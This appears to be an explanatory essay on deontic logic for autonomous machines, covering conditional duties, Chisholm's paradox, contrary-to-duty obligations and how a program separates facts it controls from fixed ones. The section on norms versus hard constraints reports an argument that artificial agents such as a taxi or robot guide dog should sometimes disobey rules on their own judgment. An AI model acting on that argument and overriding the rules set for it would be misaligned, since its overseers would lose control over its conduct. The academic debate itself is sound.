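# Obligations for Autonomous Artificial Agents: Representing What an Agent Can and Cannot Change

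## Why must a norm-governed machine know what it can change?

Deontic logic, from the ancient Greek *déon* (that which is binding or proper), is the branch of logic concerned with obligation, prohibition and permission. Philosophers built its first systems to study moral and legal language, and computer scientists now also use it to specify how artificial agents should act under rules. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, name autonomous vehicles, assistive robots and decision-support systems as machines that must choose actions in line with regulations and policies.

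A norm-governed machine needs a list of rules, a description of its surroundings, and a record of which facts it can change by acting. This record is easy to leave out. Suppose a driverless car is in the left-hand lane and an ambulance is coming up behind it. A program may well store both facts as symbols of the same type, but the car can leave its lane and cannot make the ambulance disappear. To guide the car's choice, an obligation has to concern something the car can change, such as its lane.

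### Rules that an agent can break

A norm is a rule about what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted in a given situation. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines obeying a norm as acting as it prescribes in that situation, and violating it as acting contrary to it. Logicians write O p for "p is obligatory", F p for "p is forbidden" and P p for "p is permitted", where p stands for a statement such as "the car moves right". In the simplest systems, O is the only basic symbol, since F p abbreviates O ¬p (¬ means "not") and P p means only that p is not forbidden. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, a survey of open problems, consider this account of permission naive because a code can also explicitly permit something as an exception to a duty it imposes elsewhere.

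Regulative norms oblige, forbid or permit, while constitutive norms define what counts as what. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) shows why a machine needs both. A traffic code forbids proceeding at a red light but permits turning right at one if it is safe. A human reader sees that the permission is an exception to the prohibition. A program cannot conclude this until someone adds the constitutive norm "turning right counts as proceeding". It also needs a constitutive norm to apply the word "safe", such as "moving within 1 m of another object counts as unsafe". What the machine can control under these norms depends on how they define their terms. A car that can turn right can make it true that it is proceeding, but it only partly controls whether it is unsafe, because its distance from other objects depends partly on where they move.

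An agent can break a norm but not a hard constraint. If a planner encodes as a constraint that a car cannot be in two lanes at once, it will never produce a plan in which the car is. Engineers can treat rules of conduct the same way and delete every forbidden option before the machine chooses, which specialists call a regimented system. Slavkovik and colleagues argue against doing this for every rule, because nobody can write constraints that cover every desirable and undesirable situation outside a small controlled environment, and because breaking a rule is sometimes the right thing to do. For example, a driverless taxi might speed in a 50 km/h zone because its passenger is in a medical emergency, or a robot guide dog might disobey the command to go forward because it has detected a car running the red light. They also describe a taxi that speeds on an empty road just to arrive sooner.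 A device that capped the taxi's speed would prevent speeding in both taxi cases, including the emergency.

The same authors warn against replacing norms with constraints for people, which is tempting once an activity moves online. If nobody can break a rule, the institution can't learn from violations that the rule is bad, and making the rule unbreakable may also infringe basic rights. The authors support this with a conceptual analysis of six invented examples, with no implementation. The analysis is enough to establish that norms and constraints differ, but it doesn't show how often a machine's disobedience would turn out well.

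### Ideal worlds and conditional duties

The best-known formal account of obligation is standard deontic logic, which goes back to the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. It uses possible worlds, each a complete way things might be, and assigns every world at least one ideal alternative. O p, meaning "p is obligatory", is true at a world when p holds in all of that world's ideal alternatives. O p and O ¬p can therefore never both be true, because p would have to be both true and false in some ideal world. It also follows that if p is obligatory and logically implies q, then q is obligatory. This leads to the paradox named after Alf Ross, in which a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it. Broersen and colleagues call the word "standard" a misnomer because specialists no longer treat the system as a standard, though they still explain other systems by comparing them with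 it.

This definition doesn't mention an agent. *From Ideal Worlds to Ideality* cites the philosopher David Lewis's stipulation that what is obligatory is what ought to be the case, whether or not anyone in particular has the duty to see to it. For example, if the sun shines in all the ideal worlds, then it ought to be that the sun shines.

The definition also contains no norms. An order such as "John, leave the room" is neither true nor false, but the statement that John ought to leave according to some body of norms can be true or false. Formulas like O p are usually read as such statements. A program that must work out what its norms require in a new situation therefore has to store the norms themselves, separately from the obligations that result from them.

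Most norms in a traffic code are conditional, such as "if an emergency vehicle approaches (e), the car ought to move right (r)." The two obvious ways to write this with the symbols already available both have problems. The first, e → O r, uses the ordinary "if … then" of logic. Engesser and Ciabattoni object that such a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. When no emergency vehicle is approaching, "if an emergency vehicle approaches, the car ought to block it" would therefore be a true statement of the car's duties. The second, O (e → r), puts the whole conditional inside the ideal worlds. Those may all be worlds without emergencies, so even when an ambulance actually arrives, nothing follows about what the car should do.

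Engesser and Ciabattoni instead take the conditional obligation O(r|e), "r is obligatory given e", as a basic expression that the designer writes down. They add one rule of inference: from O(r|e) and the fact e, infer O r. This step, from a conditional duty to an unconditional one by way of a true condition, is factual detachment. (It causes trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations, the duties that apply once an agent has violated some other duty.)

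### A car, an emergency vehicle and a cyclist

A simplified form of their running example needs one more letter, c, which means that a cyclist is to the right of the car. The norm O(r|e) requires the car to move right if an emergency vehicle approaches, and the norm F(r|c) forbids it to move right if a cyclist is there. The car decides whether r is true. The facts e and c are fixed, meaning that the car's current choice does not affect whether they are true.

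Three statements, each true or false, give eight possible situations. These form four pairs, and the two situations in each pair differ only in whether r is true. Traffic determines which pair is actual, leaving the car to determine whether r is true.

| Emergency vehicle (e) | Cyclist (c) | What follows by detachment | Norm violated if the car moves right | Norm violated if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
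| no | no | nothing | none | none |
| yes | no | O r | none | O(r\|e) |
| no | yes | F r | F(r\|c) | none |
| yes | yes | O r and F r | F(r\|c) | O(r\|e) |

When both an emergency vehicle and a cyclist are present, the car is both obliged and forbidden to move right. This is a contradiction in standard deontic logic. Treating the two norms as hard constraints would also fail, because the car must physically either move right or not, and neither option would be permissible. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic, the conflict is consistent and each option violates exactly one norm. Both options therefore remain available for comparison, but the car still needs a way to choose the lesser violation.

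### Two errors

Suppose a program has both norms and an accurate picture of the road, but no record of which facts the car controls. An emergency vehicle approaches, there is no cyclist, and the car is not moving right, so it is violating O(r|e). The program searches for the nearest situation without a violation and finds two that each differ from the present one in a single fact. The car moves right in one, and no emergency vehicle approaches in the other. Since neither contains a violation, the program cannot choose between them by counting violations, and it may adopt the absence of the emergency vehicle as its goal.

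The outcome is worse when a cyclist is also present, because both of the car's real options then violate a norm. Every violation-free situation therefore has no cyclist or no emergency vehicle. A program that searches over all the facts will always choose one of these situations and never compare the two things the car can do.

Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, illustrate the error with an everyday example. People may prefer that the sun shines, but they do not say that it should shine. As a simple remedy, they mention dividing propositions into controllable and uncontrollable ones and allowing obligations only about the controllable ones. A road authority may sensibly want fewer emergencies, but it is a mistake to assign that to the car as a task.

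The division must be drawn carefully, because a fact that an agent cannot simply set may still depend on what the agent does. In another of their examples, a pupil would most like to skip the homework and get a good grade, then to do it and get a good grade, then to skip it and get a bad one, and least of all to do it and get a bad one. The pupil does not directly control the grade. A program that therefore held the grade constant would find skipping better whether the grade was good or bad, and would recommend it. But homework causes good grades, and a ranking of outcomes contains no information about causes.

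The opposite error is to treat something as given when it is still open. Suppose the program works out what is obligatory given everything its sensors report, including the fact that the car is not moving right. On a widely used reading of conditional obligation, q is obligatory given p when q holds in the best of the situations in which p holds. In every situation where an emergency vehicle approaches and the car does not move right, the car trivially does not move right, so the program concludes, without using any norm, that the car ought not to move right. The dyadic (two-place) deontic logic that Pigozzi and van der Torre set out has "A is obligatory given A" among its axioms, so any fact the program takes as a condition also comes out as a duty. The axiom is harmless as a description of the situations under consideration, but a program that uses it as advice will keep the car in its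 lane without evaluating the alternative.

The same problem arises in a set of cottage regulations devised by Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, under which there should be no fence, but if there is one, it should be white. Some logics restrict the obligations they derive to keep them consistent with the facts. Pigozzi and van der Torre object that once a fence stands, these logics no longer yield the obligation to remove it, only the obligation to paint it white. They compare the fence with a notorious example, "you should not kill, but if you kill, you should do it gently". The two codes have much the same form, and the formulas do not show that a fence can be removed but a killing cannot be undone. One repair they consider is to rank the owner's actions instead of the resulting states, with removing the fence first, then painting it white, then painting it black.

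For the car, the corresponding repair is to take only e and c as given facts and leave r open. The duty to move right then follows from O(r|e) and e alone, whichever lane the car is in.

### Judging a situation and advising an agent

Neither error appears when the task is only to judge. Someone who reviews a recording of the road knows whether there was an emergency vehicle (e), whether there was a cyclist (c) and whether the car moved right (r). The norm O(r|e) was violated if e was true and r was false, and F(r|c) was violated if c and r were both true. The reviewer treats all three as known facts. An adviser to the car knows only e and c, and has to work out what r should be. This means checking for violations once with r true and once with r false while holding e and c constant, which requires knowing that r is the one to vary.

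The contrast is old in this literature. In *Diagnosis and decision making in normative reasoning*, van der Torre and Tan (1999) describe diagnosis as considering only the past and sorting violations from non-violations, whereas qualitative decision theory considers the future and reasons about decision variables, the things an agent can set. An earlier comparison by van der Torre, Ramos and colleagues (1997), *The role of diagnosis and decision theory in normative reasoning*, treats both as reasoning *with* norms and leaves reasoning *about* norms to deontic logic. Pearl (1993) had gone further in *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory*, proposing to read "You ought to do A, if C" as a statement of decision theory to fix what he saw as glaring deficiencies of classical deontic logic.

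The judge and the adviser can reach different answers about the same event. Pigozzi and van der Torre retell an example by the philosopher John Horty in which two drivers approach each other on a one-lane road, with no time to stop or communicate. Each can swerve or carry on, and they avoid a collision only if exactly one of them swerves. Suppose both carry on. Afterward, one driver can truly say that he ought to have swerved, because given what the other driver did, swerving would have prevented the crash. But no one could have given him that advice beforehand, because swerving would have caused a crash if the other driver had also swerved, and he could not control the other driver's choice. Horty concludes that the driver may regret his choice but cannot be blamed for it.

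Control also matters when judging blame. Slavkovik and colleagues list lack of ability among the recognised excuses for violating a norm. A car whose steering has jammed while a siren sounds behind it violates O(r|e), and so does a car whose software ignored the siren. The test for a violation gives the same result for both, so to treat them differently, an investigator has to know that the car with the jammed steering could no longer change r.

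## When does a fact trigger a duty?

An ambulance behind the car triggers the duty to move right by factual detachment, and the program can safely take the ambulance as given. The inference is harder to justify when the condition is something the agent is doing, and harder still when that condition is a violation. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the standard example of a duty triggered by a violation in 1963, and Pigozzi and van der Torre note that logicians still check such examples first whenever someone proposes a new deontic logic.

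### Chisholm's four sentences

The example concerns a man, whom later writers call Jones, and neighbours who need his help:

1. It ought to be that Jones goes to help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

Write g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming". With conditional obligations as basic expressions, the sentences become O g, O(t|g), O(¬t|¬g) and ¬g. O(¬t|¬g) is a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only when Jones has violated his duty to go. Two short derivations now give opposite results:

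- Deontic detachment: Jones ought to go (O g), and given that he goes he ought to tell (O(t|g)), so he ought to tell (O t).
- Factual detachment: Jones does not go (¬g), and given that he does not go he ought not to tell (O(¬t|¬g)), so he ought not to tell (O ¬t).

Standard deontic logic does not allow O t and O ¬t together, yet the four sentences describe an ordinary situation. *Critical analysis of the Carmo-Jones system of Contrary-to-Duty obligations* (2010) defines a paradox as a set of sentences that is coherent in natural language but becomes inconsistent when translated into a given logic.

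Both inferences look sound in other cases. *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts* (Saint Croix and Thomason, 2014) illustrates deontic detachment with a payroll rule. If employees ought to work on weekdays that aren't holidays, and ought to be paid for every day they work, then they ought to be paid for those weekdays. For factual detachment, the paper uses a card game in which a player wins money by picking a face card. If the left card is a queen, the player should choose it, so once we learn that it is a queen, we conclude that he should choose it.

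The clash does not depend on treating conditional obligations as basic. Loewer and Belzer (1983), in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, require a translation to keep the four sentences consistent and independent, so that none follows from another, and they find no translation into standard deontic logic that does both. The most natural translation, with sentence 2 as O (g → t) and sentence 3 as ¬g → O ¬t, yields both O t and O ¬t. Writing sentence 3 as O (¬g → ¬t) avoids the contradiction, but this formula follows from O g, because "if he does not go, he does not tell" is trivially true in every world where he goes. Writing sentence 2 as g → O t fails, as e → O r did for the car, because it follows from the fact that he does not go.

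A basic conditional obligation makes the four sentences consistent and independent, but only as long as the logic has at most one of the two detachment rules, and either choice causes problems. With deontic detachment alone, Jones has a duty to tell his neighbours he is coming even when he stays at home, and the logic cannot derive the duty not to tell them. Azizah al-Hibri's system uses only factual detachment, without restriction. Jones then has a duty not to tell, but he never had a duty to tell, even while he could easily have gone. Loewer and Belzer find this implausible because at one time he ought to have gone and told his neighbours, and later he ought not to tell them.

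### Waiting until the condition is settled

In 1975 the philosopher Patricia Greenspan proposed restricting factual detachment so that a condition triggers its duty only once it is too late to change the condition. DeCew (1978), in *The Problem of Conditional Obligation*, describes this as a temporal restriction on obligation statements, and Silk, in *Why ‘Ought’ Detaches*, calls the inference "unalterability detachment". In 1981 Richmond Thomason developed a deontic logic based on tense. Such logics distinguish the time at which an obligation holds from the time it is about. In an example from Broersen and colleagues, a patient is obliged now to be at the dentist's tomorrow.

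Time alone does not explain why a duty to tell should give way to a duty not to tell. Loewer and Belzer add the explanation by ranking histories, meaning complete courses of events, from best to worst. Their definitions are as follows:

- A statement is settled at a given time if it is true in every history that agrees with the actual one up to and including that time.
- A statement is obligatory at that time if it is true in all the best of those same histories.

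At each moment, the agent is obligated to bring about one of the best histories still open to it, according to a fixed ranking. The obligation can change over time because the set of open histories changes.

Jones has four possible histories. Adapted from the ranking Pigozzi and van der Torre give for a case with the same structure, they are, from best to worst: he goes and tells, he goes without telling, he stays home without telling, and he stays home after saying that he is coming. Before the last moment at which he can leave, all four are open. The best is the one in which he goes and tells, so he ought to go and he ought to tell. After that moment, only the two histories in which he stays home remain. The better one is the one in which he does not tell, so he now ought not to tell. O t holds at the earlier time and O ¬t at the later one, so there is no contradiction.

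It may have been true all along that Jones would not go. On this account that truth triggers nothing until it is settled.

Saint Croix and Thomason give an example with the same structure, but with money at stake. A queen lies on the left and a two on the right, and Jones picks a card in each of two rounds.

| First choice | Second choice | Payoff | Still open after he picks the two first? |
|---|---|---|---|
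| queen | queen | $500 | no |
| queen | two | $0 | no |
| two | queen | $250 | yes |
| two | two | $350 | yes |

At the start, Jones ought to pick the queen in both rounds, which would earn him $500. If he picks the two first, he can no longer get the $500, and he ought to pick the two again for $350 instead of the queen for $250. An onlooker could still say that Jones "ought to be" picking the queen in the second round, meaning that he would be if he had started properly. Saint Croix and Thomason call this an impractical use of "ought". They account for both uses by evaluating each against a different set of alternatives. For the practical use, they propose supposing by default what is beyond the agent's control and letting what depends on the agent's actions vary.

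The restriction to open histories has the odd effect that whatever is settled counts as obligatory, because it is true in all the open histories and hence in the best of them. Loewer and Belzer admit that it sounds disturbing to say that Hitler's murders now ought to have happened. They reply with Thomason's version of the contrast between advising and judging, which he calls contexts of deliberation and contexts of judgment. A judge looks back to a time before the deed, when histories without it were still open, and asks what was obligatory then. A court can likewise say that Jones ought to have gone, although the duty to go no longer holds at the time of the trial.

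A settled condition is still not enough. Loewer and Belzer's rule for inferring an obligation to do B at a given time has four premises:

- B is obligatory given A.
- A is settled at that time.
- B is still possible at that time.
- A is "ethically sufficient" for B, which means roughly that no further fact would change whether B is obligatory or forbidden.

They explain the last premise with the Riggs case, in which a man murdered his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance under the will. The will was valid, and an heir under a valid will ought to inherit, but the court refused his claim because another settled fact, the murder, was relevant. For the car, an approaching ambulance is ethically sufficient for moving right only if no other fact, such as the presence of a cyclist on the right, could change the verdict. A program that infers the duty to move right (O r) from the ambulance's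 approach (e) alone assumes this premise without checking it.

### When nothing forces the moment to pass

In Chisholm's story, the time for leaving runs out. Prakken and Sergot, who devised the cottage regulations, also wrote a version without a deadline: there should be no dog; if there is a dog, there should be a warning sign; if there is no dog, there should be no sign; there is a dog. Pigozzi and van der Torre grant that explicit times make Chisholm's paradox disappear "in a way", but hold that timeless versions like this one still pose the core problem.

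The owner can give the dog away on any day, so it is never settled that there will be a dog tonight. The best history still open is always one in which the dog goes and nobody puts up a sign. The time-based rule therefore keeps producing a duty to remove the dog and never produces a duty to warn visitors. An owner who intends to keep the dog would get no useful advice from the rule about the sign.

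José Carmo and Andrew Jones developed a logic for cases like this in a series of papers from 1997 to 2022. *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016) presents their main idea as a distinction between what is factually possible and what is potentially possible. Carmo and Jones explicitly let the decisions of the agents concerned help determine what is fixed. The dog's presence can therefore be fixed in the present situation because the owner has decided to keep it, even though the situation could have been otherwise.

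Their models give each world w two sets of worlds. The actual versions of w are the worlds still open in the current context, and the potential versions are those that are open when one also allows for what the agents could have done. Each world has at least one actual version, every actual version is also a potential version, and w is always a potential version of itself. This gives two kinds of necessity:

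- □ₐ A, "A is actually fixed", is true when A holds in all the actual versions.
- □ₚ A, "A is fixed even potentially", is true when A holds in all the potential versions.

◇ₐ A and ◇ₚ A denote the corresponding possibilities. If the owner is set on keeping the dog, □ₐ dog and ◇ₚ ¬dog are both true.

The function ob assigns to each context (a set of worlds) the statements that are obligatory in it. An actual obligation, Oₐ B, is true when B is obligatory in the context made up of the actual versions and false in at least one of them. An ideal obligation, Oᵢ B, which the *Critical analysis* calls a potential obligation, is defined in the same way with the potential versions. Because B must be false somewhere in the context, a fixed fact can never be an obligation, and Loewer and Belzer's odd side effect does not arise. The conditional O(B|A) is true when A and B are jointly possible and B is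 obligatory in every context that contains only A-worlds and at least one B-world.

The rule of detachment follows directly from these definitions:

from O(B|A), □ₐ A, ◇ₐ B and ◇ₐ ¬B, infer Oₐ B.

If A is actually fixed, the current context contains only A-worlds. If B is actually possible, the context also contains a B-world, so B is obligatory in that context by the definition of O(B|A). If ¬B is also actually possible, B is an actual obligation. Replacing every subscript a with p gives the corresponding rule for ideal obligations.

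Because the dog owner cannot change the fact that there is a dog, O(sign|dog) yields an actual obligation to put up a sign. The unconditional duty to have no dog yields an ideal obligation, and since there is a dog, the logic records a violation. Once Jones has missed his chance to leave, he likewise has an actual obligation not to tell and an ideal obligation to go. These two obligations do not contradict each other because they concern different contexts, and the logic still records that he failed in his duty.

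### Trouble with the function ob

The detachment rule says nothing about how the obligations of different contexts relate to one another. Carmo and Jones laid down conditions for this, labelled 5(a), 5(b) and so on, and most of the technical objections concern them. Condition 5(a) excludes impossible obligations. Under 5(b), two statements that coincide within a context are either both obligatory in it or both not. Two further conditions carry obligations from one context to another:

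- 5(d): if something is obligatory in a narrow context, then in any wider context it is obligatory that either the narrow context does not obtain or the duty is fulfilled.
- 5(e): if something is obligatory in a context, it stays obligatory in every narrower context where it is still possible.

Condition 5(e) is attractive for a machine because it keeps a duty in force as more facts become fixed. If the car ought to move right, it should still have that duty once it is also fixed that the road is wet.

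Carmo and Jones conjectured in 1997 that they could add 5(e) to their other conditions. Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen recalls in *“A new approach to contrary-to-duty obligations” characterized* that he refuted the conjecture in a student term paper of 1996, and in 2017 he published a conflict between the conditions in *Studia Logica*. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, shows that given 5(a), 5(b), 5(d) and 5(e), once someone has violated a duty, everything that is still possible becomes obligatory.

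Jones's case shows why:

1. In the context of all four possibilities, Jones ought to go.
2. Leave out the possibility that he stays home and tells. Going is still possible in this narrower context, so by 5(e) it is still obligatory there.
3. Return to the full context. By 5(d), it is obligatory that either Jones goes or the omitted possibility obtains, which amounts to "he goes or he tells".
4. Now fix the fact that he stays home. "He goes or he tells" is still possible, since he can tell, so by 5(e) it remains obligatory.
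5. Among the possibilities in which he stays home, "he goes or he tells" is true exactly when he tells. By 5(b), he ought to tell.

Replacing "he tells" with "he does not tell" in the same steps gives the opposite duty. Step 3 resembles Ross's paradox of the letter, where the extra disjunct seemed harmless, but here that disjunct becomes a real duty as soon as the agent cannot bring about the original one.

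Kjos-Hanssen also classifies every finite model of the 1997 system with 5(e) included. Each model either has no obligations, has nothing to avoid, or has a single forbidden world and a single duty, to avoid that world. Chisholm's example needs at least two worlds in which Jones violates his duty to go, one where he tells and one where he does not, so the system cannot represent the example it was designed for.

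One solution is to keep 5(d) and weaken 5(e), so that obligations still extend to weaker statements but do not always hold in narrower contexts. Another is to keep 5(e) and drop 5(d). For each option, Kjos-Hanssen describes a simple model that satisfies both a primary duty and a contrary-to-duty obligation.

Carmo and Jones published a revised system in 2022. It merges two obligations into one only where it is possible to fulfil both, whereas the 1997 system merged them even when they were incompatible, and so could not represent a real conflict of duties. Kjos-Hanssen's 2026 paper finds a milder explosion in the revision. A student, James, is taking an exam with the grades A, B, C, D and F, in falling order. The argument uses 5(b), 5(e) and a further condition, 5(f), by which anything obligatory in two contexts is also obligatory in the context that combines them:

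1. Given that the grade is A or B, it ought to be A. Given that it is C or D, it ought to be C.
2. By 5(b), in each of these contexts the grade ought to be "A or C".
3. By 5(f), given that the grade is A, B, C or D, it ought to be "A or C".
4. An A becomes unavailable. "A or C" is still possible, so by 5(e) it is still obligatory given that the grade is B, C or D.
5. By 5(b), given B, C or D, the grade ought to be C.

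The conclusion is that James ought to get a C although he could get a B. Kjos-Hanssen checked the mathematics in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, so the derivation is not in doubt. A designer could reject one of the starting judgments, but "A rather than B" and "C rather than D" are hard to give up. The problem is more likely to be 5(e), which keeps "A or C" in force after James has lost the chance of an A, which was the reason for it. An artificial agent using this logic could skip its second-best option whenever it lost its best one.

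None of this affects the two kinds of necessity. The detachment rule depends only on the definitions of the operators, and a designer could keep the rule while using a different account of ob.

### Ranking worlds

An older family of logics derives obligations from a ranking of worlds. Bengt Hansson introduced the approach in 1969, and Lennart Åqvist later made it a modal logic. In Åqvist's weakest system, E, O(B|A) again means that B holds in all the best A-worlds, where an A-world is best if no other A-world is better. In *Dyadic Obligations*, Ciabattoni, Olivetti and Parent (2024) prove that testing whether a formula is valid in E is no harder, in terms of complexity class, than in ordinary propositional logic. They also give a procedure that returns either a proof or a counterexample.

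Such a ranking handles the exam correctly. With an A out of reach, the best remaining grade is B, so James ought to get a B. "A or C" was obligatory only because the best grade, an A, made it true. Pigozzi and van der Torre connect this behaviour with the economist Kenneth Arrow's principle of rational choice that when some options are removed but some of the best ones remain, those are the best of what is left. Condition 5(e) is stronger, since it preserves a duty even when all the best options are gone.

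The ranking of Jones's four possibilities makes O g, O(t|g) and O(¬t|¬g) true together, but adding ¬g as a fact does not change his obligations. O ¬t is still false, because it requires that Jones does not tell in the best worlds overall, and in the best world he goes and tells. Pigozzi and van der Torre note that the solution represents the three norms but barely accounts for the fact that he does not go.

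A restricted form of factual detachment does hold in E. The system has a necessity operator, □, which Ciabattoni and colleagues read as "settled as true", and □A is true when A holds in every world of the model. If ¬g is settled, the best worlds in which Jones does not go are the best worlds in the whole model. O(¬t|¬g) and □¬g therefore give O ¬t, which is Greenspan's rule. But the duty to go is lost, because the model contains no world in which he goes, and "he does not go" counts as obligatory. A model with only one kind of necessity can represent the fallback duty or the violation, but not both. Carmo and Jones need two kinds of necessity to represent both.

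Preference-based logics also have trouble with exceptions. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, takes up a long-standing complaint by John Horty, illustrated by three rules of etiquette: do not eat with your fingers; put your napkin on your lap; if you are served asparagus, eat with your fingers. Being served asparagus should cancel the rule about fingers and leave the rule about the napkin in force. The usual semantics instead treats this exception as a violation. If nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds, and everyone does in the best asparagus worlds, then no asparagus world is among the best, and it follows that you ought not to be served asparagus.

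One earlier repair avoids this conclusion by dropping the general rule about fingers altogether. Parent objects that a program can then no longer check whether someone has complied with it. His own semantics ranks worlds twice, once by how good they are and once by how normal they are, so that asparagus can be unusual without being bad. It also lets a conclusion lapse when new information arrives. A more specific obligation overrides a general one under three conditions:

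- The two obligations cannot both be fulfilled, given the hard facts.
- The condition of the specific obligation implies that of the general one, but not the other way round.
- The condition of the specific obligation is compatible with fulfilling the general one.

The last condition separates exceptions from violations. Suppose the car ought to move right if an emergency vehicle approaches. The norm "If an emergency vehicle approaches and there is a cyclist on the right, do not move right" overrides this one, because the presence of a cyclist does not in itself mean that the car has failed to move right. The norm "If an emergency vehicle approaches and the car does not move right, it ought to stay in its lane and stop" does not override it, because its condition already includes the violation. In that case, the duty to move right stays in force and the car has broken it. When an override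 applies and the agent obeys the specific norm, under Parent's ranking, the general norm is not violated.

### Feeding in facts

In 2000, David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced input/output logic, which starts from norms, each a pair consisting of a condition and a duty. The logic takes a set of facts as input, finds every norm whose condition follows from them, and returns the duties as output. This step, factual detachment, is its basic operation. Some versions also feed the output back in as input, which adds deontic detachment. *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning* (Piazza and Sabatini, 2025) describes such norms as inference rules and contrasts them with the modal approach, in which an obligation is a kind of truth.

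The version with both produces a clash for Jones, because the norm to go returns g even when the input is ¬g. The constrained version, published in 2001, avoids this by using only the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the input. Here, this excludes the unconditional norm to go. The norms O(t|g) and O(¬t|¬g) remain, and the output is that Jones ought not to tell. If the input is empty, all three norms can stay, and the output is that he ought to go and to tell.

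Conflicts between norms are different because they may produce several largest sets. With an ambulance behind and a cyclist on the right, one set keeps the norm to move right and another keeps the norm against moving right. A designer can either accept only the duties that every set supports, which here means accepting neither duty, or rank the norms and use the ranking to pick a set.

Parent proves that the part of his system that deals with obligations translates faithfully into constrained input/output logic. Preference-based logics have traditionally handled contrary-to-duty obligations better, while norm-based logics have been better with exceptions. Horty had listed unifying the two as an open problem. The translation shows that the two methods can agree to a considerable extent, although one starts from preferences and the other from norms.

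Input/output logic does not settle which facts a program should supply. Pigozzi and van der Torre introduce the problem by supposing that the input is unalterably true, and they quote Hansson's advice to "make the best out of the sad circumstances". The logic computes the consequences of this assumption but has no test for whether it holds. If a designer enters ¬g while Jones still has time to leave, the constrained version drops the norm to go, just as it would once it was too late. In the same way, the cottage owner loses the duty to remove a fence that is standing but could be taken down.

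### A fact the agent could still prevent

The approaches differ when an agent will certainly bring a fact about but could still prevent it. Suppose the car's planner has settled on staying in its lane and nothing will change that plan, although the lane to the right is free and the car could still move over. The traffic code also requires a car that does not move right for an emergency vehicle to stop where it is. If the program treats "the car does not move right" as a trigger for this duty, the car stops in front of the ambulance even though the lane beside it is free.

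Loewer and Belzer consider a case of this type and deny that the fact triggers a duty. In their version of Chisholm's story, a woman called Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother and to call ahead. Suppose that doing neither is better than buying the ticket without calling, and that she will not in fact call. If it is not yet settled whether she will call, they say, we certainly do not want to conclude that she now ought not to buy the ticket, since she could still do both.

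Ordinary language is less strict. In Saint Croix and Thomason's example, Jones ought to assist his neighbours, but he will not go, so he ought to tell them he is not going to assist them. The conclusion sounds right even if he could still go. In their account, the assertion that he will not go removes the alternatives in which he does, and "ought" then applies to those that remain. The two duties can't be combined into a duty to assist them and tell them he won't, because each assumes a different set of alternatives.

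The strict rule can also prevent a duty from ever arising. Suppose Jones's last train leaves at seven, and he can reach his neighbours by telephone only until six. At six he can still go, so his staying home is not settled, and he has no duty to warn them. After seven it is settled, but he can no longer warn them, and Loewer and Belzer's rule requires that he still be able to fulfil the duty. The duty to warn therefore never arises. Carmo and Jones can avoid this gap. If Jones has firmly decided by six to stay home, his staying is actually fixed, and he has an actual obligation to telephone. His ideal obligation to go remains, so the decision does not clear him of the violation.

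Their solution carries a risk of its own, since an agent could change its actual obligations just by making up its mind. For the car, staying in the lane would become a fixed fact as soon as the planner chose it, and the actual obligation to move right would lapse. A program that used only actual obligations would never reconsider its choice. (Philosophers who call themselves actualists and possibilists disagree about the related question of whether an agent's own predictable failures tomorrow should count as given today.)

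Whether a fact is fixed also depends on who has the duty. If Jones's wife knows that he will not go and she cannot persuade him, his staying home is fixed for her, even at six o'clock, and she ought to warn the neighbours. It is not yet settled, because Jones could still go. Requiring a trigger to be settled would therefore be too strict for most dealings between agents. The car should make way for the ambulance even though it is not settled that the ambulance will reach it, since the driver could turn off at the next junction.

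In these cases, a fact triggers a duty when it is fixed for the agent that has the duty. When the car chooses its lane, its program should leave r open, whatever the current plan. The program can still use the plan to prepare a fallback, such as braking early enough to stop if the lane change fails, as long as preparing it does not remove the option of moving right.

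## How can a program sort fixed facts from controllable ones?

A program needs some way to tell that the ambulance is a fixed fact and the lane is a choice. A designer can supply either a list of the facts the agent controls or a causal model from which the program works out what each action would change. Boutilier proposed the list in 1993, in *A Modal Characterization of Defeasible Deontic Conditionals and Conditional Goals*, and Pearl based his decision-theoretic reading of "ought" on a causal model the same year.

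### Three classes of statement

Boutilier starts from atoms, the simplest statements a program stores, such as "it will rain" or "the robot has an umbrella". The designer divides them into controllable atoms, which the agent can make true or false directly, and uncontrollable atoms. For each controllable atom A the agent has two actions, do(A) and do(¬A), which change A and nothing else. Since most statements that matter to an agent combine several atoms, he derives three classes of statement from this division:

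- A statement is controllable if, for every assignment of truth values to the uncontrollable atoms, some assignment to the controllable atoms makes it true and some other one makes it false.
- A statement is influenceable if this holds for at least one assignment to the uncontrollable atoms.
- A statement is uninfluenceable if it is not influenceable.

Every controllable statement is therefore influenceable too. For the car, r is a controllable atom and e an uncontrollable one.

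| Statement | Narrowest class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The car moves right (r) | controllable | The car can do so or not in any traffic |
| An emergency vehicle approaches (e) | uninfluenceable | No choice of lane affects it |
| The car violates O(r\|e), so e is true and r is false | influenceable | The car decides this only when e is true |
| The car moves right exactly if an emergency vehicle approaches | controllable | Moving right makes it true if e is true, and staying put does if e is false |

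An uninfluenceable statement is a fixed fact in all circumstances, and even an influenceable one is fixed in some. For example, when no emergency vehicle approaches, the car cannot violate O(r|e) whatever it does. The last row shows that control in this sense does not require knowledge. The car counts as controlling whether its lane matches the traffic even if it cannot see the traffic, because the definition lets the right choice differ between situations.

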